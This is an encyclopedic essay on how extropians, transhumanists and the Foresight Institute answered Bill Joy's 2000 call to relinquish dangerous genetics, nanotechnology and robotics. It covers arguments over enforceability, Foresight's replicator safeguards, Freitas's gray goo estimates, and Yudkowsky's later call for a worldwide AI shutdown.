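# Extropian and Transhumanist Responses to Bill Joy's Call for Relinquishment

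## What Bill Joy proposed and who answered him

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could lead to human extinction, and that people should give up developing their most dangerous forms, which he called relinquishment. Those who answered him included transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits; extropians, who follow the strand of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More founded; and the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on nanotechnology. They replied that no authority could enforce a ban, that a ban only some developers obeyed would be more dangerous than none, and that Joy was asking humanity to give up a future worth having.

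Joy was an unusual person to make such a proposal because he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had worked on the Java programming language. The reporter John Markoff (2000), writing on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale, noted that such warnings had until then usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which forecast that humans would gain near immortality by merging with robots. He then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots in a free market to price biological humans out of existence. In the summer of 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 manufacturers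 could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be powerful enough to make Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions achievable.

### The case for stopping

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics under the initials GNR, using "robotics" to mean intelligent machines, including artificial intelligence. In his view, self-replication set these technologies apart from earlier dangerous ones. A bomb explodes only once, but an engineered virus, a robot that could build other robots, or a nanotechnological replicator (a tiny machine that carries the instructions for copying itself) could keep multiplying after its maker released it. Joy had worked on computer networks for twenty-five years. Runaway copying there at worst disables a machine or a network, but he thought that runaway copying of physical things could do far more damage. He feared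 that genetics could produce a designed plague, and that nanotechnology could lead to "gray goo", in which escaped replicators consume the biosphere.

Joy then argued that access to weapons of mass destruction would widen. Nuclear weapons had, for a time at least, required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activities. Joy expected the GNR technologies to require none of these. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for what individuals or small groups might then do. In Casey Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he said that as genetics and nanotechnology turn into work done on computers, the barrier to entry falls and finally disappears. He granted that biologists in 2000 still needed laboratory experiments, so his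 claim was a forecast. The forecast matters because, if making a pathogen continues to take skilled hands and special equipment, few people can do it and inspectors have something to look for.

Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about an ordinary business venture causing a disaster that nobody had foreseen. Later in 2000, at a conference in Maine, he compared the spread of these technologies to giving every passenger on a plane a button that could crash it (The Christian Science Monitor, *Our changing face*, 2000).

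Joy thought commerce made the danger worse. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories and for military use, whereas companies were developing GNR technologies almost exclusively for the market. These companies were competing with one another, and nobody profited from publicising the dangers. Humanity was entering the century, he wrote, with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He took the atomic bomb as a warning. The Manhattan Project's physicists started work because they feared Hitler would get the weapon first, yet they continued after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. He thought an arms race over GNR was perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun.

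Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. These are informed guesses, and Joy did not derive his own figure from them. He found it alarming that even Kurzweil, an optimist, put the odds no higher.

Joy saw relinquishment as the only option left after he rejected two alternatives, space settlement and defensive shields. Some of those who took the danger seriously proposed settling space quickly. Joy asked who would be responsible for the majority left behind on Earth, and he doubted that distance would help, because the settlers would probably take the same problems with them. He thought defensive shields could not be built in the time available and would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop.

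### What relinquishment would cover

Joy defined relinquishment as restricting work on any technology that is "too dangerous", and he proposed to do this by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

The scope of this proposal is far from clear. Joy never listed the technologies that are "too dangerous", and he did not condemn whole fields. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, and when discussing enforcement, he wrote of relinquishing only "certain GNR technologies". But he wanted to limit knowledge as well as devices, and limits on knowledge restrict research at an earlier stage than a ban on products does. He also wrote that if humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was headed, it might then understand what to relinquish, which comes close to admitting that nobody could yet list the technologies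 to give up.

Readers interpreted Joy's proposal differently. On the extropian side, More's press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000) describes him as rejecting genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence outright. The editorial note at the head of Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) describes him as opposing research on self-replicating technologies, a much narrower position. Joy's own later remarks did not settle the matter. According to a Foresight Institute news digest, he called for some limits on the information that individuals can access at a debate at Carnegie Mellon University. But according to the account quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research*, he said at the Maine conference that he was simply calling for a return to common sense, and that those who thought he wanted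 to ban some types of research had misread him. The Maine statement is hard to reconcile with the definition of relinquishment in *Wired*, since a limit on the pursuit of knowledge is, on any ordinary reading, a limit on research.

The vagueness of Joy's proposal matters because someone would have to decide in advance which technologies to relinquish. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos raised this objection in a reply that the Foresight Institute excerpted at the time. He argued that people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether the car was good for society, yet Joy wanted them to make such judgments before a technology exists. Joy could answer that extinction is a special case because we cannot wait for hindsight, but he would still need a way to tell which technologies pose that risk.

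### How Joy meant to enforce it

Joy drew the most hope from the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He thought verification would be difficult but not "unsolvable", and proposed an inspection regime similar to the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to check compliance in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to open their work to scrutiny, which they would resist if it exposed their trade secrets, so he suggested giving them new forms of intellectual property protection in exchange. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and blow the whistle on violators even if they faced serious personal consequences.

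Joy acknowledged that inspection on this scale would conflict with individual privacy and companies' wish to keep information to themselves, and he expected strong resistance to the "loss of privacy and freedom of action". He also thought the task harder than the one governments faced in 1945. Nuclear technology divided reasonably well into civil and military uses, and radioactivity is easy to measure. The GNR technologies do not divide so neatly, and Joy held that the difficulty of verification is proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden activity from legitimate activity. The unclear scope of his proposal therefore also makes it hard to enforce, because inspectors would not know what counts as a violation.

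The atomic history Joy recounted is not encouraging. In 1946 the United States put forward the Baruch Plan, which grew out of a proposal that states hand nuclear weapons work over to an international agency. Joy described that proposal as a form of relinquishment, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. He told Markoff he doubted whether anyone could rein in development in the commercial world, and he told Walker that society would have to invent institutions for making such decisions. In 2000 he offered a direction and a list of requirements, but not a worked-out policy.

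### The organisations that replied

The Foresight Institute is the oldest of the organisations relevant here. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) recounts that the engineer Eric Drexler founded it in 1986 with Christine Peterson, then his wife, to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology and work towards its safe use. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of products by machines that place molecules with atomic precision, an idea Drexler had set out that year in *Engines of Creation*. The institute dealt only with this technology and had no official doctrine about what humans should become. Joy had spoken at its first nanotechnology conference, in 1989, and had warned there that scientists could not do their work without worrying about the ethical issues.

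The Extropy Institute grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and T. O. Morrow launched in 1988 with a first issue of fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*. They founded the institute in 1992, and its e-mail list became a meeting place for people interested in life extension, machine intelligence and the transfer of minds to computers. More had coined a creed based on principles such as "boundless expansion" and "self-transformation", and Bostrom notes that the movement had a clear libertarian flavour in its early years. This helps to explain why an inspection regime on Joy's scale would have little support there.

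The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organization for transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some of its earlier gatherings. Its founding documents were the Transhumanist Declaration and the Transhumanist FAQ. The Declaration is easy to confuse with More's *The Extropian Principles*, also from 1998, which is subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration". More's text defines one form of transhumanism, while Bostrom describes the association's Declaration as a consensus statement for the whole movement.

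Some people were active in more than one of these places. Max More contributed to the association's FAQ. Greg Burch, whom LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff* lists as a vice president of the Extropy Institute, helped to draft Foresight's safety guidelines. The programme of the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, a regular in extropian discussions, as session leaders. An editor of Foresight's news pages wrote of his own "extropianism". The outlooks still differed. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Brian Atkins (2000) told the extropians' list after that meeting that he had found the participants surprisingly conservative. He reported that very few of them wanted to speed up the "singularity", the point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee, and he was disappointed that Foresight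 meant to stay with nanotechnology.

### The order of events

Some texts that later readers take for replies to Joy are older than his essay. The Transhumanist Declaration dates from 1998. Foresight's guidelines go back to a workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999, where Drexler, Burch, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and nine others drew up rules for developing nanotechnology safely. Merkle attached a draft to his testimony to Congress that June. Joy's own position was still forming. In his talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 2 October 1999, printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), he already warned of powerful technologies in the hands of small groups, but he asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. He proposed relinquishment in the *Wired* article in March 2000.

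The first large public confrontation followed within three weeks. On 1 April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", with Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and the computer scientist John Holland as main speakers and Merkle on the panel. Peterson sent the announcement to Foresight's friends, warning that things might get "a bit heated" and asking them to help keep the tone friendly. One of them, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, passed it on in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000).

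A spectator whose report appeared in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) estimated the audience at 700 to 800. Joy and Merkle clashed several times. Merkle argued, in the spectator's paraphrase, that one has to get to the new technology first because someone with a worse view of the world might otherwise do so. When Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, Merkle avoided a direct answer. Kurzweil drew laughter by reading out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all work on software and hardware. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every line of research at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise. The spectator plainly sympathised with Joy and wrote from memory, so the exact wording deserves little weight. The concession is still believable, because Kurzweil's written reply that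 October also called for ethical guidelines and oversight.

More's essay *Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future* is dated 7 May. He announced it to the press on 18 May, and Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More joined him in the rebuttal. The next day, Foresight's members met in Palo Alto for a weekend called "Confronting Singularity", an event for about 200 people according to the Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000). The agenda included the choice between embracing new technologies and relinquishing some of them. Joy attended, and the organisers had tentatively scheduled him for a session on whether programmers who work on human-level AI should take a Hippocratic oath.

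According to the Foresight Institute's programme for the weekend, the Monterey group was arguing over whether its guidelines were ready for wide publication when the *Wired* article appeared. Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, chairman of a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, then revised the text after a critical review by the nanotechnologist Robert Freitas. The Foresight Institute released the first public version on 14 June 2000 and announced it in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

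## The argument that a ban cannot be enforced and would make the world less safe

Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment was both unethical and unworkable. He thought it unethical because new technology might save sick and ageing people. His practical objection, which he said Kurzweil had already made well, starts from the number of people who would have to agree.

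Joy's plan fails unless everyone complies. More thought it obvious that six billion people would not give up technologies that promised them military strength, for both attack and defence, and huge medical and material benefits that many of them badly needed. Governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these terrify people and are fairly easy to detect. More asked how anyone could then stop every company, government and hidden group from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

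More also argued that a failed ban would be worse than none, because responsible developers would obey it and leave the most powerful tools to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Unilateral relinquishment, he wrote, "means unilateral disarmament", and he hoped Joy would never become the Neville Chamberlain of twenty-first-century technology. He wanted open societies to speed up, so that they would have the most advanced knowledge when an attack or accident came from elsewhere. He wanted them to use that lead to build defences against hostile nanotechnology, to decode and deactivate engineered pathogens faster, and to find ways to limit a runaway artificial intelligence.

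People outside the extropian movement also doubted that a ban could be enforced. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, wrote within days of Joy's article that his inspection regime did not seem very practical. Later transhumanists made the argument in more detail. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, quotes the philosopher Mark Walker, who compared a ban on genetic engineering to the American prohibition of alcohol. Prohibition failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment for brewing were widely available, and Walker thought the same was becoming true of genetics. He also expected countries with advanced genetic technology to refuse to disarm without good assurances that all the others would. Verdoux added that a ban would drive the work underground, where amateurs would handle dangerous technology with less control than professionals have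 in a laboratory.

### What More granted and what he left out

More accepted that developers might voluntarily give up inherently dangerous designs where safer ones existed, and he thought this could reduce the hazard of accidents, but he objected that only the cautious would do so. He also took runaway AI seriously, and considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger beside it. His remedy was for people to absorb machine intelligence into their bodies and organisations as it developed, so that humans and machines never became rivals. This remedy has the same weakness he found in Joy's, because it depends on developers building AI that people can merge with, and More had just argued that careless developers would ignore any such guidance.

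Max More's case for speed also requires defence to keep up with attack, which Joy had denied when he rejected defensive shields. More replied that only the most advanced knowledge gives open societies any hope of defending themselves. Even if this is true, it does not show that the knowledge would be enough.

The ban More attacked was wider than the one in Joy's essay. He took Joy to be calling for an end to genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology and robotics, along with "all associated fields", and he listed implants that restore hearing and sight among the things people would lose. Although he quoted Joy's (2000) definition, which covers only technologies that are "too dangerous", he did not limit his criticism to those. He also treated Joy's words "we could agree, as a species" as an assumption of the plan, although in Joy's text they follow an "if". Verdoux, himself a transhumanist,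 thinks the movement often misdescribes its critics in this way. He reads Joy and others like him as wanting to give up only particular kinds of technology.

The overstatement weakens More's claim about benefits. Most people would give up little under a narrow ban, so more of them might accept it, and nobody would have to go without a hearing implant. However, the military temptation to break the ban would remain, and a narrow ban is harder to police than a broad one because forbidden work looks much like related work that is permitted.

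The charge of tyranny is the least developed part of the essay. More promised two further replies to Joy, one on the loss of our humanity and one arguing that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail. Neither seems to have appeared. Nanotechnology Now's *extropian papers*, a list last updated in 2015, includes only the May 2000 essay, and none of the posts listed in More's newsletter *Extropic Thoughts* from March 2024 to September 2025 is a reply to Joy. More needed to explain why relinquishment would bring oppression without making the world safer, since a government intrusive enough to be tyrannical might also be intrusive enough to make a ban work.

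### When an unreliable ban lowers the risk

More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. He accepted the form of the argument, agreeing that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction with little sacrifice. But he disputed the numbers Joy had implicitly assumed.

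An illustrative calculation with invented figures makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that the risk of human extinction is 20 percent with open development, 30 percent under a ban that some developers evade, and 2 percent under a ban that everyone keeps. If *p* is the probability that everyone keeps the ban, the overall risk under a ban, in percent, is

2*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 28*p*.

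The ban reduces the risk only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than 10/28, or about 36 percent. Max More put that chance at "practically zero", and at zero the ban raises the risk from 20 to 30 percent. Joy gave no figure, but he called verification difficult but not "unsolvable", so he evidently thought success was much more likely than More did.

The threshold depends as much on how dangerous an evaded ban is. If evasion raises the risk only to 22 percent, a ban with more than a 10 percent chance of success lowers the overall risk. If an evaded ban is no more dangerous than open development, any chance of success is enough. More's argument therefore needs both his claim about feasibility and his claim about disarming the responsible, because a ban that is unlikely to succeed might still be worth trying, leaving aside its other drawbacks, unless its failure makes matters worse.

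The same calculation can include his fear of tyranny. A permanent worldwide police state would count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. If a ban that everyone obeyed carried a further 10 percent risk of such a state, its total risk would be 12 percent and the threshold would rise to about 56 percent.

### Joy's precedent and what followed it

Joy's best evidence that a country can relinquish a technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then committed other states to do the same. Hughes (2007) reports in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their programmes afterwards, and that Soviet scientists explored combinations of strains of anthrax, smallpox,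 plague and Ebola. The convention, in force from 1975, provided no means of investigating or punishing violations.

Governments spent the 1990s discussing spot inspections of laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the proposed inspection agreement, partly to protect the commercial secrets of biotechnology companies and partly to keep American biodefence research secret. (Hughes mistakenly wrote that the United States withdrew from the convention itself; it abandoned the inspection talks but remained a party.) Joy had foreseen this conflict between inspection and trade secrets and hoped that new intellectual property protection would settle it.

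The record supports More's argument about evasion. One of the two most powerful signatories cheated on a ban covering a weapon that few people openly defended. But the record gives much less support to his claim that a partial ban leads to disaster. The United States gave up germ weapons without losing the knowledge that More thought open societies would need. It kept the rest of biology, and Hughes credits its later biomedical industry with the capacity to respond to a biological attack.

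According to Joy, the United States gave up biological weapons because it concluded that developing them would create new threats to itself. They would take an enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. In the disarmament argument, More assumed that the leader in a technology is the safest party. But if the leader's discoveries spread quickly, it may be supplying its enemies, and restraint can be sensible even if others cheat. Whether the leader is safest depends on how easily others can copy the technology and how much of it a defender needs.

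Other restraints have lasted better. Max More treated nuclear weapons as a plain failure of control, yet only North Korea has joined the nuclear powers since he wrote, and nine of nearly two hundred states now have the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, explains only part of this, because making a bomb also requires rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for.

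In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a member of the extropians' e-mail list, argued against relinquishment but allowed that a strong backlash might keep human cloning secretive, expensive and rare. Many countries have since banned it, and nobody has produced a verified cloned child. But cloning a person brings little military or commercial advantage, so few people have a strong reason to defy the ban. The technologies Joy wanted to relinquish, by contrast, offer large rewards to whoever develops them, and he expected them to need no rare materials or large facilities.

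### Regulation with inspectors and sanctions

James Hughes, a sociologist and former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and with More that governments would not ban the technologies. But he thought voluntary codes and national rules were also inadequate. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and call for penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

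Hughes acknowledged how intrusive this would be. Dangerous biological or nanotechnological work can be done in very small premises, and he considered the idea of a "facility" irrelevant to AI, so monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's information networks. He cited the biologist George Church's proposal for controlling the machines that make DNA. Manufacturers would fit them with electronic locators, program them not to make the DNA of dangerous pathogens, sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. Hughes also wanted authorities to review certain kinds of research before publication. He noted that in 2005 Kurzweil and Joy, who rarely agreed, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome.

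Regulation has one clear advantage over a ban in More's own terms, because countries keep the benefits and so have less reason to refuse. Hughes pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the safety of civilian nuclear power while looking for hidden weapons programmes. He called its progress slight, and admitted that monitoring systems can be deceived and that supranational enforcement might sound as quixotic as relinquishment. Military advantage gives countries a motive to cheat under a licence, as it does under a ban. Hughes and Joy therefore differ less in practice than their labels suggest, since both need inspections that governments and companies have resisted.

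Hughes's point about defences is harder for More to answer. While More expected that faster development in open societies would produce protection, Hughes argued that private firms see little profit in preventing a hypothetical catastrophe. Bioshield, a US programme begun in 2004 to obtain vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, had struggled to attract drug companies because governments would be almost the only buyers. If Hughes is right, faster development alone will not produce the defences More relied on, and governments will have to pay for them.

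### Yudkowsky's change of position

Some members of the extropians' list sympathized with Joy from early on. In April 2001 one of them, Eugene Leitl, wrote that Joy was "right on the money" about AI and that researchers should hold back until they were ready. Yudkowsky replied that slowing down would increase the danger. He argued that people who cannot tolerate any existential risk will prefer a 1 percent chance of no risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk to a guaranteed 20 percent risk, even though the gamble carries an average risk of about 59 percent. He attributed this error to Joy, but the 1 percent figure was Yudkowsky's own, and Joy would not have accepted it.

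*Creating Friendly AI* explains why the figure is so low. A society can control cloning just by keeping it rare, but Yudkowsky argued that relinquishing AI or nanotechnology means preventing anyone from ever developing it even once. He objected to Joy's repeated use of "we" because it assumed more unity than humanity has. If people could agree not to build AI, he argued, they could more easily agree to end world hunger. Cheaper computing would bring AI within reach of disobedient nations, then of factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". If society outlawed the research, the leading project would probably belong to a rogue state or a fringe group, which would care less about safety. He challenged anyone who hoped to halt the progress of computing to rid the planet of nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

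Yudkowsky also objected to regulation. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a safe AI and let a court verify compliance. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence of ignoring the importance of politics. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, not on confidence that he knew how to regulate.

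Twenty years later Yudkowsky had reversed his position. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. His response in TIME, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023), called for a complete, indefinite and worldwide shutdown. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis about superhuman AI.

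Yudkowsky defended that thesis in January 2026 in an online debate with More and two other veterans of the extropians' list, the artist Natasha Vita-More and the researcher Anders Sandberg. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, presented him as an advocate of a global halt and More as a defender of progress through informed risk-taking. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides openly with the transhumanists, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. More answered that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help. Others in the debate preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety.

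Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger from open development had risen. In 2001 he expected that making an AI friendly would take perhaps a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, or less, so it mattered greatly whether a careful group built one first. By 2026 he regarded friendly AI as a failed project, because developers cannot inspect the inner workings of current systems and, he thinks, have almost no chance of aligning a superintelligence built in the same way. If any developer's superintelligence would kill everyone, a responsible developer is no safer than a hostile one, and More's warning about disarming the responsible is no longer a reason to oppose a ban. In the illustrative calculation, the risk from open development is then at least as high as the risk under an evaded ban, so even a small chance that a ban would succeed favours trying one.

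This argument depends on an estimate that the other participants in the debate did not share. It also does not answer his own objection from 2001. Inspectors can find large data centres more easily than a lone hacker's basement, but cheaper computing could still reduce the equipment that a violator needs. Governments have also not abolished nuclear weapons, which was the test he once set for them. His treaty relies on threats of force, whereas Joy had hoped for agreement and professional conscience, so More's earlier charge of dystopia applies more directly to the treaty than to Joy's plan.

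As of early December 2026, no such treaty exists, but proposals for a ban have reached the United States Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September (*Reason*, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and would pause advanced development. Without matching action abroad, it would be a partial ban in More's sense, binding only American developers. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December (*Newsweek*, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, December 2026). Casar has named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress.

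## The Foresight Institute's alternative: safeguards in place of a ban

Members of the Foresight Institute agreed with Joy that nobody should build certain machines. They thought engineers could rule those machines out by design and keep the rest of nanotechnology.

Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's guidelines, published in June 2000, is strictest about escape. Artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The drafters suggested making replicators depend on a single artificial fuel or on artificial "vitamins", substances that do not occur in nature, so that an escaped machine would run out of supplies. They also suggested making replicators depend on instructions broadcast from outside, routing their control signals so that no part works alone, and programming in a date on which they stop working.

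The drafters also wanted to prevent replicators from evolving. Living things evolve because some copying errors are mild enough for the altered descendant to survive and reproduce. The guidelines therefore call for any replicator that carries its own blueprint to encrypt it, so that a single copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. The faulty copy cannot build anything, so it cannot pass the error on. The drafters were less strict about evolution than about escape, since they only "discouraged" evolution in manufacturing systems.

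Foresight modeled its safeguards on the rules for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health adopted in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories had kept submitting their experiments for review under those rules although they did not have to. Foresight likewise started with a voluntary code, but expected later versions to be specific enough for governments to enforce, perhaps with random inspections and stiff penalties. Its openness to enforcement put it closer to Joy than the public quarrel suggested.

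The timing suggests that the attention Joy's article drew hastened publication, and Joy also contributed to the text. In May 2000 he joined a discussion of version 3.6 that Neil Jacobstein led, and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. This would give them a financial reason to be careful, since insurers can charge more for risky work. The published version is milder. It proposes insurance discounts for organisations that certify their compliance, and mentions insurance requirements only as a possible means of enforcement later.

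### Merkle's broadcast architecture

Drexler's original 1986 design was for assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, each carrying a complete set of plans. Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture removes the plans from the machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains how the architecture works.

A large central computer under human control stores the plans and works out the movements needed to build the product. It then transmits simple instructions to many tiny constructors, for instance through changes in pressure. Each constructor stores no plans and only carries out an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left", then waits for the next. The constructors can build more constructors if the computer sends the right instructions, but they stop when the transmission stops. A constructor that escaped would receive no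 instructions and could build nothing. Freitas and Merkle quote a 1992 passage in which Merkle called such machines "gutless wonders".

The architecture also makes constructors smaller and simpler, and lets an operator switch them quickly to a new product. Manufacturers would therefore have commercial reasons to adopt it, which matters because the code is voluntary.

However, the design does not prevent deliberate misuse. The person who controls the computer can broadcast instructions for weapons, and a hostile engineer can put the plans back inside the machine. Merkle's session at the May 2000 gathering dealt with this problem. According to the Foresight Institute's programme, the broadcast architecture and similar methods could effectively eliminate accidental gray goo, but nanotechnological weapons would require active countermeasures prepared in advance.

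### How fast gray goo could spread

Robert Freitas, who worked with Merkle at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic estimate of how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, started from the smallest such machine he thought plausible. It would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. He assumed that carbon would be the main building material, and that the world's living matter held enough of it for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. If one machine weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms multiplied exponentially and nothing slowed its descendants, they would reach that mass in

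100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or a little over two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would need weeks to spread around the world, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to about 40 minutes.

Waste heat makes such speed unlikely. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, so a population that grew too quickly would boil or burn the living matter it fed on. He calculated the shortest possible time for the final doubling, in which the replicators consume the second half of the biosphere, at different levels of global warming. The table also gives his results for machines that release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram.

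| Warming of the Earth's surface | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 °C | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
| About 19 °C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| About 92 °C (water boils) | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

Replicators can therefore be fast or hard to detect, but not both. Freitas put the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring at about 4 °C of warming, and thought 20 months was plenty of time to mount a defence. Slower replicators might escape thermal detection, but inspectors could find them by sampling soil and water. New plant growth would also replace some of what they consumed.

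This reassurance depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, which would shorten the warning time from months to hours. Freitas answered that no known design came close to that efficiency, and that early machines were unlikely to do much better than natural enzymes.

He also described a case with far less warning, which he called gray dust. Airborne replicators would take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, and could blot out the sun within two days of the first machine's release. If monitors detected them only when they blocked 1 percent of sunlight, about three and a half hours would remain before they blotted out the sun. More sensitive monitors might give an earlier alarm. Freitas proposed keeping a stock of defensive robots that could not copy themselves and would filter the air with microscopic nets. Launched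 from a million sites, they could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The dust could block the sun before they finished, but it would then stop multiplying exponentially, and the robots could catch up.

Freitas considered accidental gray goo highly unlikely because a replicator able to digest all kinds of living matter would take long, deliberate work to design. He still called for an immediate international moratorium on building nonbiological replicators that forage for themselves. He wanted computer simulations to continue, along with satellite surveillance and research on defences.

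### Safeguards or prohibition

Foresight's guidelines contain a sharper version of More's argument against partial relinquishment. They grant that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but argue that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. They acknowledge reasonable arguments on both sides of the treaty question and endorse no particular treaty.

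Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who had helped to draft the guidelines, developed the argument further in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He raised the figure to 99.999 percent and warned that rogue states would gain a monopoly while everyone else lacked countermeasures. He thought a ban would be hard to define. If it covered only assemblers, researchers could do most of the work legally and finish in secret. If it covered everything that might lead to an assembler, it would include chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could also easily hide their work, because they used computers and inexpensive microscopes, some of them homemade.

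The percentages make this argument look more precise than it is, because the danger depends on what the evaders can accomplish rather than on their number. The Foresight Institute itself said in June 2000 that full development was still decades away. A ban that removed nearly all the researchers, funding and published results might keep the remaining few from finishing for a very long time. The argument is stronger once others have solved the hard problems and a small group only needs to copy the solutions.

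In 2000 Reynolds had also argued that limits might lengthen the "window of vulnerability". The Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* quotes his reasoning that attackers may have the advantage while nanotechnology is young, but that defenders will probably be able to contain them once it matures. The window opens when someone can build a dangerous replicator and closes when a defence is ready, so relinquishment lengthens it only if it delays the defence more than the weapon. Reynolds had grounds to expect this, since the people most likely to build defences are those who would obey a ban. But if attackers depend on the published work of law-abiding researchers, a ban delays them as well, and may postpone the window without lengthening it.

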